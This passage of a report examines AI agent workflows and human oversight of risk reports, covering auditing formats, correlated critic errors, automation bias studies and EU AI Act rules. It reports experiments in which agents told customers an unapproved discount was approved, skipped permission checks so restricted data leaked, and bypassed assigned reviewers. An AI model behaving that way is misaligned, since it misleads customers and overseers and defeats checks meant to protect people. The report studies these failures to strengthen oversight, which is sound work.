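Researchers built simulated office workflows in which agents with different jobs can each act reasonably but together break a company rule. In one, a finance manager says that he is personally inclined to support an 18 per cent discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. A later summary leaves out that qualification, the customer database then lists the request as reviewed, and the final email tells the customer that the discount is approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted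 for approval. From the log, the researchers could see that the decision most often changed first in the database's status field.

An AI auditor then examined the logs of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a known failure. For every finding, it had to name the point where the agents' work met, trace how the problem developed, state which rule was broken, and cite the log steps that showed this. Ma and colleagues compared its results with those of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it wrote its findings as free text.

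| | Strict format | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures found | 44 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Findings whose citations led to a recorded step | 80 of 81 | 42 of 87 |

The format made far more of the model's findings checkable, though it hardly changed how many failures the model found. Any organisation could copy the format with little effort.

A citation can lead to a real step that does not prove the finding, so Ma and colleagues assess separately whether the step proves it. The auditor reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs that had no planted failure. Some of these problems may be genuine, and others may be false alarms.

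The format helps make findings checkable, but the model also matters, contrary to Ma and colleagues' conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 did nearly as well with the same format, but Grok 4.20 found only 18 of the 44 known failures, and the citations in a quarter of its findings did not lead to a recorded step.

### What a model was told to do and what it did

A role records what a model was assigned to do. A model listed in the table as the "critic" was told to criticise, but it may have read only the draft and replied "Looks good".

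In one simulated office workflow, a specialist agent could check what information a person was allowed to see before answering their request. It never did so in 90 runs, and in 70 of them someone received restricted information without permission. Another workflow had to send a contract to a suitable reviewer, but in 149 of 240 runs it bypassed the reviewer who had access to the relevant company policy. A role table for either workflow would have listed a safeguard that went unused in most runs.

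Medical systems have the same problem. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 cases in which several agents discussed a medical question, often in roles such as cardiologist or radiologist. In 43 per cent of them, at least one agent failed to apply the specialist knowledge its role called for.

That figure may be too high. An automated auditor did the counting, and when medical experts checked 200 problems of various kinds that it had flagged, they rejected 48. Even so, telling a model that it is an expert in company insolvency doesn't guarantee an expert's analysis of the valve supplier, so a reviewer needs to read what the agent wrote.

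### Whether the named model gave the answer

An organisation that rents access to a model may not know whether the model it chose handled every request. The hosting service can send some requests to another model, perhaps a cheaper one when demand is high or a more restricted one when the topic triggers a safety filter. Risk reports often discuss attacks, disease outbreaks and weapons, so they could trigger these filters more often than most work.

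The log should include both the model name in the request and the name the service returns with each reply. The returned name is still only the provider's claim about which model ran. A signed record from protected hardware, like the one Wenzel and colleagues built, would be much stronger evidence, but the provider would have to supply it.

A customer can also send the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers. This works well if the provider has replaced the model for everyone, but much less well if the provider sends only some requests to another model. If a random 5 per cent of requests go to the other model, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of a set of 20 test questions will reach it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the provider selects requests by topic, harmless test questions may never reach the other model.

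A provider can also change a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Möller used a preview version of Gemini for the 300-page test and warns that providers' updates can change the results. Once a provider withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the original run or do a source removal test with that version. Rerunning the saved prompts and documents on a newer model would test a different workflow.

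Saved outputs are more useful to a reviewer than exact model version numbers. If the model that extracted the auditor's resignation no longer exists, the reviewer can still compare the saved claim with the saved filing.

### Critics that share the drafter's mistakes

Many workflows have one model draft a conclusion and another criticise it. This helps less when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Models are often trained on similar text, so both may make the same factual error or misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

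Suppose the drafter gets 10 per cent of claims wrong, and the critic would also get 10 per cent wrong if it judged them by itself. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

Chance that the critic misses a drafter's error = 0.1 + 0.9*ρ*

Out of 1,000 claims, the drafter gets 100 wrong. The number that get past the critic is:

| Correlation between errors | Errors that the critic misses |
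|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |

The critic is equally accurate in every row. With a correlation of 0.8, it catches only 18 of the 100 errors, but the role table still lists an independent check.

An organisation can estimate the correlation between its own two models' errors. It gives both models the same 200 questions with known answers and counts how many questions both get wrong. If each model gets 20 wrong, about two of those should overlap by chance. If 11 overlap, the correlation is 0.5. The questions should resemble the real work, because two models may fail independently at arithmetic but make the same mistakes about a foreign court system.

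Even models with different weaknesses can influence one another once they exchange messages. Zhu and colleagues found that agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98 per cent of cases, but a single repetition was enough for a case to count, so the problem is less serious than the figure suggests. Other results are more worrying. In 29 per cent of cases, the final answer gave too much weight to an agent's supposed authority, and in 5 per cent, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view. Agents sometimes chose the same answer for incompatible reasons, and the system then reported a consensus.

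A reviewer who sees that five agents gave the same answer should therefore check what each one produced before it received the others' answers. If the workflow didn't save those first answers, the agreement is weak evidence, because four of the agents may have copied the fifth.

Moghaddam and Alipour accept agreement between two independent models as a reason for more confidence, which is reasonable if somebody has measured how independent the models' errors are. Möller is more cautious about the agreement between DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave the same label to 138 of 182 flagged cases (76 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent expected by chance). Möller warns that shared training data may make such agreement look more reassuring than it is, and uses the 44 disagreements to show where people need to look.

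Möller also used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess the eight cases that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had kept for further review. Opus kept five, classified two as borderline and rejected one. Both models come from Anthropic, and Möller says this was not an independent check. Readers can judge the check's independence only because the paper names the models, which is the best argument for publishing role tables.

A critic from the same family can still be useful. In Zyskind's test, models caught most of their own mistakes when they checked each cited paper in a separate step. The critic in the valve workflow should likewise get the filing and the claim, without the drafter's reasoning or its rating of "likely". The log should show exactly what the critic received.

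## What human reviewers catch and miss

A person usually makes the last check on a risk report and may notice mistakes that the drafting model and its critic share. People often call this a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different jobs, from a manager who skims the finished report and signs it to an analyst who weighs the evidence before seeing the AI's rating.

### Four jobs with the same name

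Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much a person's answer can change the result. They borrow from computability theory, the study of what machines can calculate, and treat the person as a source the machine consults while it runs. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different sets of possible results.

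In "trivial monitoring", the machine asks no real queries, and the person can only stop it or let it finish. In "endpoint action", the machine asks one real query at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction", it asks several, so the person's answers shape later steps. For example, the valve workflow would use involved interaction if it asked a buyer whether two similarly named companies were the same before it counted the lawsuits.

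A reviewer of the valve report might have any of these jobs:

| Job | What the reviewer can change | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the finished report | Whether the organisation issues it | Mistakes that read plausibly |
| Check a sample of claims | The claims in the sample | Errors outside the sample, and missing evidence |
| Rule on disputes that software flags | The disputed items | Mistakes that the software didn't flag |
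| Judge the evidence first, then read the AI's conclusion | The conclusion | Documents that the workflow never showed them |

A manager who can only sign the report or send it back is doing trivial monitoring, however senior they are. Chiodo and colleagues think this arrangement is especially vulnerable to fatigue, uncritical trust in the machine and a lack of courage to stop the process. They also warn against blaming every failure on the person, because the cause can also lie with the machine, how the organisation arranged the work, the screen or document the person sees, or outside pressures.

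Their main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The operator had to keep their hands just above the wheel without touching it, and had been idle for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them, and first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking down, allegedly at a phone. Legal liability fell on the operator, not Uber. A manager who gets a 60-page risk report fifteen minutes before a deadline is in a similar position, with more time but far more to check.

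Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But a long exchange makes it harder to work out which decision caused a mistake, even if someone recorded every answer.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the valve report makes 400 claims. A reviewer picks 60 at random, checks them against their sources and finds no mistakes. A common rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

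Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of claims checked

That is 3/60, or 5 per cent, so about 20 of the 400 claims could still be wrong. (The exact limit is about 18, because 60 is a sizeable share of 400.) The chance of getting a clean sample falls slowly as the number of errors rises:

| Wrong claims in the report | Chance that a random 60 includes none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 44% |
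| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 4% |

These figures depend on the reviewer recognising every error in the sample. If the reviewer misses one in five, the highest plausible error rate rises to about 6 per cent, or roughly 25 claims.

A single false claim can make the conclusion wrong. Suppose the rating of "likely" depends on a report that the supplier missed a loan payment, and that report is false. A sample of 60 of the 400 claims has a 15 per cent chance of including it, and a reviewer who overlooks one error in five has a 12 per cent chance of catching it. To have a 95 per cent chance of including that claim, the reviewer would have to check 380 of the 400.

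It's much better to start with the claims that carry the conclusion. The reviewer might list the 25 that matter most, check all of them, and spend the other 35 checks on a random sample of the remaining 375. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the false claim is on the list, and the reviewer still overlooks one error in five, then

Chance of catching it = 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 35/375) ≈ 0.73

This is about six times the chance from random sampling, for the same number of checks.

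The calculation assumes the reviewer can tell which claims matter. The report's emphasis is a poor guide if the reasons it gives didn't produce the rating, so the reviewer should also include claims from any source whose removal changed the result. The random sample gives some protection against a badly chosen list. Neither method will reveal the bank's agreement to refinance the supplier, because none of the 400 claims mentions it.

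When a reviewer finds no problems in a sample of citations, that can also be a reason to check the reviewer's work. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, 23 per cent of even the best model's citations failed the fact check. At that rate, the chance that a sample of 60 citations contains no failures is less than one in a million, so a reviewer who reports none probably hasn't read the sources properly.

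### How people perform when they check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, such as accepting that a healthy supplier will fail. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

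In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision. People and AI together tended to do best when the people were better than the AI to begin with, which is becoming less common as models improve.

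*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. PULSE produces several lists of possible diagnoses, searches the medical database PubMed for evidence on the leading ones, and then gives its answer. Its first choice was right in 57 per cent of the cases, compared with an average of 35 per cent for five junior specialists working alone.

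The five specialists then read PULSE's output and diagnosed the cases again. Each corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their earlier mistakes, and they finished with 48 to 56 per cent of the cases right. All five improved a lot but still did slightly worse than PULSE alone.

Six other doctors had PULSE's output from the start. The published percentages allow a comparison of the two groups, with each range running from the lowest doctor to the highest:

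| | Judged first, then saw PULSE's output | Saw PULSE's output from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5 junior specialists | 3 junior specialists, 3 residents |
| Final diagnosis right | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| Right in the 35 cases where PULSE was wrong | 0–3 cases | 3–14 cases |
| Wrong in the 47 cases where PULSE was right | 4–10 cases | 6–20 cases |

These results are surprising because making people judge first is a standard remedy for automation bias. The doctors who judged first ended up agreeing with PULSE more, and when PULSE was wrong they almost never finished with the right answer.

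That doesn't mean PULSE misled them. They may have got most of those 35 cases wrong before they saw its output, and Huang and colleagues say that doctors rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. The groups were also made up of different people, and only one included residents, so the order of work may not explain the difference. Still, an organisation could not have relied on these five specialists to catch the agent's mistakes.

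Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied a task closer to an audit. They asked 71 students to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes unaided and 12 minutes with help from three AI agents. One agent suggested messages that might provoke a failure, another judged whether a failure had occurred, and the third drafted the student's report.

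The help made students better at finding failures, raising their average success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent of the messages they sent. Messages they wrote themselves also succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9 per cent) than in the unaided session (4.4 per cent). The suggestions may have taught them something, though six students said that seeing examples had narrowed their own ideas.

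Students were much less critical when the AI gave them a finished judgement. The judging agent flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

The 150 unedited reports alone don't prove carelessness, since leaving a good draft unchanged is sensible. But by the researchers' measure of success, only 51 of the 310 messages produced the intended kind of failure. Some of the other flags may have caught different failures, but the gap is so large that students probably accepted many false alarms. The students were beginners in a classroom with 12 minutes and little at stake, and professional reviewers might well question the drafts more.

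### Checking extracted facts

Results are more encouraging when the reviewer has to check a specific fact against a document. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two data extraction processes within six real systematic reviews. In one, older versions of Claude extracted data from the studies and a person checked the results. In the other, people did all the work. The assessors who scored the results did not know which process had produced them.

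| | AI extraction with a human check | Human-only extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of recorded values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Share of the available data missed | 10.6% | 13.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The comparison covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study and evidently didn't make these reviewers worse. An earlier test in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* also favoured people working with AI, but it had only two participants.

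In both processes, what people recorded was nearly always right, and their most common mistake was missing something. A risk report has the same weakness. A reviewer who checks the extracted claim about the auditor's resignation has the filing open at the right page, but nothing prompts them to look for a refinancing agreement that the model didn't extract.

Some organisations will want to save more time by having people check only the doubtful items. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes software that selects which items people check. Out of 272 extracted values, it accepted 116 without human review, sent 154 to a person and rejected 2. Five of the 116 accepted values were wrong, an accuracy of 95.7 per cent.

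The reported overall accuracy of 98.2 per cent also works out at five errors in 272, so it seems to count every value that went to a person as correct. Reviewers make mistakes, so the true accuracy would probably be lower. The estimated saving was a third of the work of checking every value. That may be worth five unseen errors in a table of minor facts, but not if one of them is the missed loan payment.

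### Whether explanations and citations help

Reviewers tend to like a conclusion that comes with reasons. But earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much. Explanations reduce this over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task unaided.

This suggests that a citation helps only if the reviewer can check it quickly. A link to a 400-page filing looks just as reassuring as a link to the paragraph about the auditor's resignation, but the reviewer is much more likely to read the paragraph. Citations that nobody opens can make the reviewer more confident without making the review more accurate. Huang and colleagues didn't test a version of PULSE without the evidence, so their study can't show how much the evidence itself helped.

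*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health workers who use AI to draft clinical documents, found an average checking rate of 70 per cent. Those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, and those who had seen errors checked more. Some who checked less may have sensibly concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey can't distinguish them from people who were careless.

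In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke criticise the usual design, in which AI recommends an answer and then gives reasons for it. They argue that asking for the reviewer's own judgement first only partly solves the problem, because the reviewer must still work backwards from the AI's answer to make sense of it.

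They discuss AI tools that instead present evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one, or that ask questions about the reviewer's own reasoning. For the valve supplier, a tool could list the lawsuits and the missed payment beside the refinancing agreement, with no rating, or ask the reviewer what would have to be true for the company to survive.

### The case against relying on review

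Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 human oversight policies and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the promise of oversight therefore makes flawed tools look acceptable and lets agencies keep using them without fixing the faults. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person who was supposed to catch it. Green wants agencies to justify using a tool at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

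Official advice on AI tools that write up medical consultations has the weakness he describes. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of this advice, found that the documents all make the clinician's check the central safeguard but differ on what it involves. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters a patient's record. This makes doctors responsible for the check without establishing how many mistakes they can be expected to find.

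Green's argument is strongest against signing off a finished report, and weaker against checks that produce evidence of how well they work. West Midlands Police had several layers of command above the person who used Copilot, and the invented football match got past all of them. Gartlehner and colleagues measured a human check in real use and found that it did the job at least as well as the old method. An organisation can measure its own checks in the same way on a smaller scale.

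### Measuring the reviewer

Review time is the easiest thing to record. A reviewer who approves a 400-claim report in 20 minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each claim and can't have checked them all. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the senior specialist averaged 446 seconds per case and took longer over harder ones, while the residents averaged 254 seconds and showed no clear sign of slowing down for difficult cases. An organisation can limit how many reports one person reviews in a day, but this only helps if reviewers use the extra time to check claims.

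Planting errors in a report is a direct way to measure what share of them a reviewer catches. A colleague changes ten claims in the reviewer's copy, such as a date, a company name or the direction of a payment, and keeps a list of the changes so that none end up in the real report. If the reviewer finds seven of the ten, they catch about 70 per cent of such errors. If they also find 14 genuine mistakes, the report probably contained about 20 (14 ÷ 0.7), so about six remain.

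Ten planted errors are too few to estimate reviewers' detection rate precisely. Finding seven of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors across many reports, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. A genuine lawsuit against a company with nearly the same name, for example, is much harder to notice than an invented supplier.

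The record should also include overrides, the cases in which a person rejects or changes the AI's conclusion. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording each exchange between an expert and an AI system in a standard form with eight fields. These include the AI's recommendation, its reasons, how much harm a mistake could do, whether the expert overrode the recommendation and what the expert chose instead. Another model scores how well the recommendation fits the organisation's policy and how well the evidence supports the reasons. In a made-up example, an AI system recommends refusing a mortgage because the applicant has a short employment history, which research shows is weak evidence, and a loan officer overrides the recommendation.

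Tempest-Walters hasn't yet tested whether these scores predict bad outcomes, but the records would be useful even without the scores. The ARISMA checklist includes a similar record, a log of the AI's exclusions that people reversed. Park and colleagues could count the 150 unedited reports only because their software had kept both the AI's draft and the student's submitted version. Many organisations save only the final version, so they couldn't count unedited reports this way.

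A low override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a reviewer changes two ratings in a hundred, either the workflow is very good or the reviewer accepts almost everything. Planted errors can show which. It also helps to record the reviewer's first judgement before they see the AI's, because this shows how often the AI changed their mind, and later events may show whether the change was an improvement. The record is useful for this even though judging first didn't keep the doctors independent in the study by Huang and colleagues.

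Reviewers can also use AI. The results from Park and colleagues suggest using it to find material for the reviewer to check, such as passages that contradict the report, and leaving the verdict to the reviewer. This AI needs testing too, because it may miss the same things as the model that drafted the report. Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems. These professionals wanted to know what an AI-assisted audit had covered, how it had produced each finding and whether the auditing agents still worked properly.

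Planting errors and recording reviewers' first judgements might double the cost of reviewing a report, so an organisation might do this only for one report in ten and for every conclusion with serious consequences. That would still give it much better grounds for relying on its reviewers than a policy saying that a person checks everything.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. Developers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias.

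A reviewer can know all about automation bias and still sign a report after 20 minutes, so awareness is a modest goal. The developer is also only partly in control. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for dealing with the bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer can improve what the reviewer sees on screen, but the employer decides how many reports the reviewer has to check.

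*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the system's automatically generated logs that it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

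Keeping logs for six months would be too short for many risk assessments. If the valve report predicts failure within a year, the organisation could delete the log before anyone knows whether the prediction was right. The misconduct investigation into the Birmingham report was still going on ten months after the force wrote it. Neither article requires the organisation to record overrides or to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

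A nominal human decision may not satisfy European law. The EU's data protection rules restrict decisions that machines make alone. Chiodo and colleagues describe a case involving the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which the courts treated a decision as automated even though a person formally made the final call.

The EU AI Act's oversight rules were due to apply to many high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

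Much of this work will remain outside these rules even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers assessing a natural person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and assessing a natural person's risk for life or health insurance. A bank that uses AI to assess an individual loan applicant is therefore covered, but a manufacturer that uses it to assess a valve company isn't, because a company is not a natural person. The Act also excludes AI that governments use exclusively for national security, which leaves out much intelligence analysis.

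For policing, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page makes a similar distinction. Systems that estimate whether a suspect will reoffend or help police judge whether an informant is credible are high-risk. Systems that predict where burglaries will happen or whether a large crowd will become dangerous fall outside the policing categories. AI that an EU police force used to assess disorder at a football match would probably fall outside them too, provided it didn't assess individual fans. These boundaries could still change, since the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were only a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

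The Commission also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a person, such as one that collects and sorts convictions and probation reports into a case file. The Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems don't apply to that system, and if it leaves out a record in the offender's favour, the officer who reads the file may never know the record exists.
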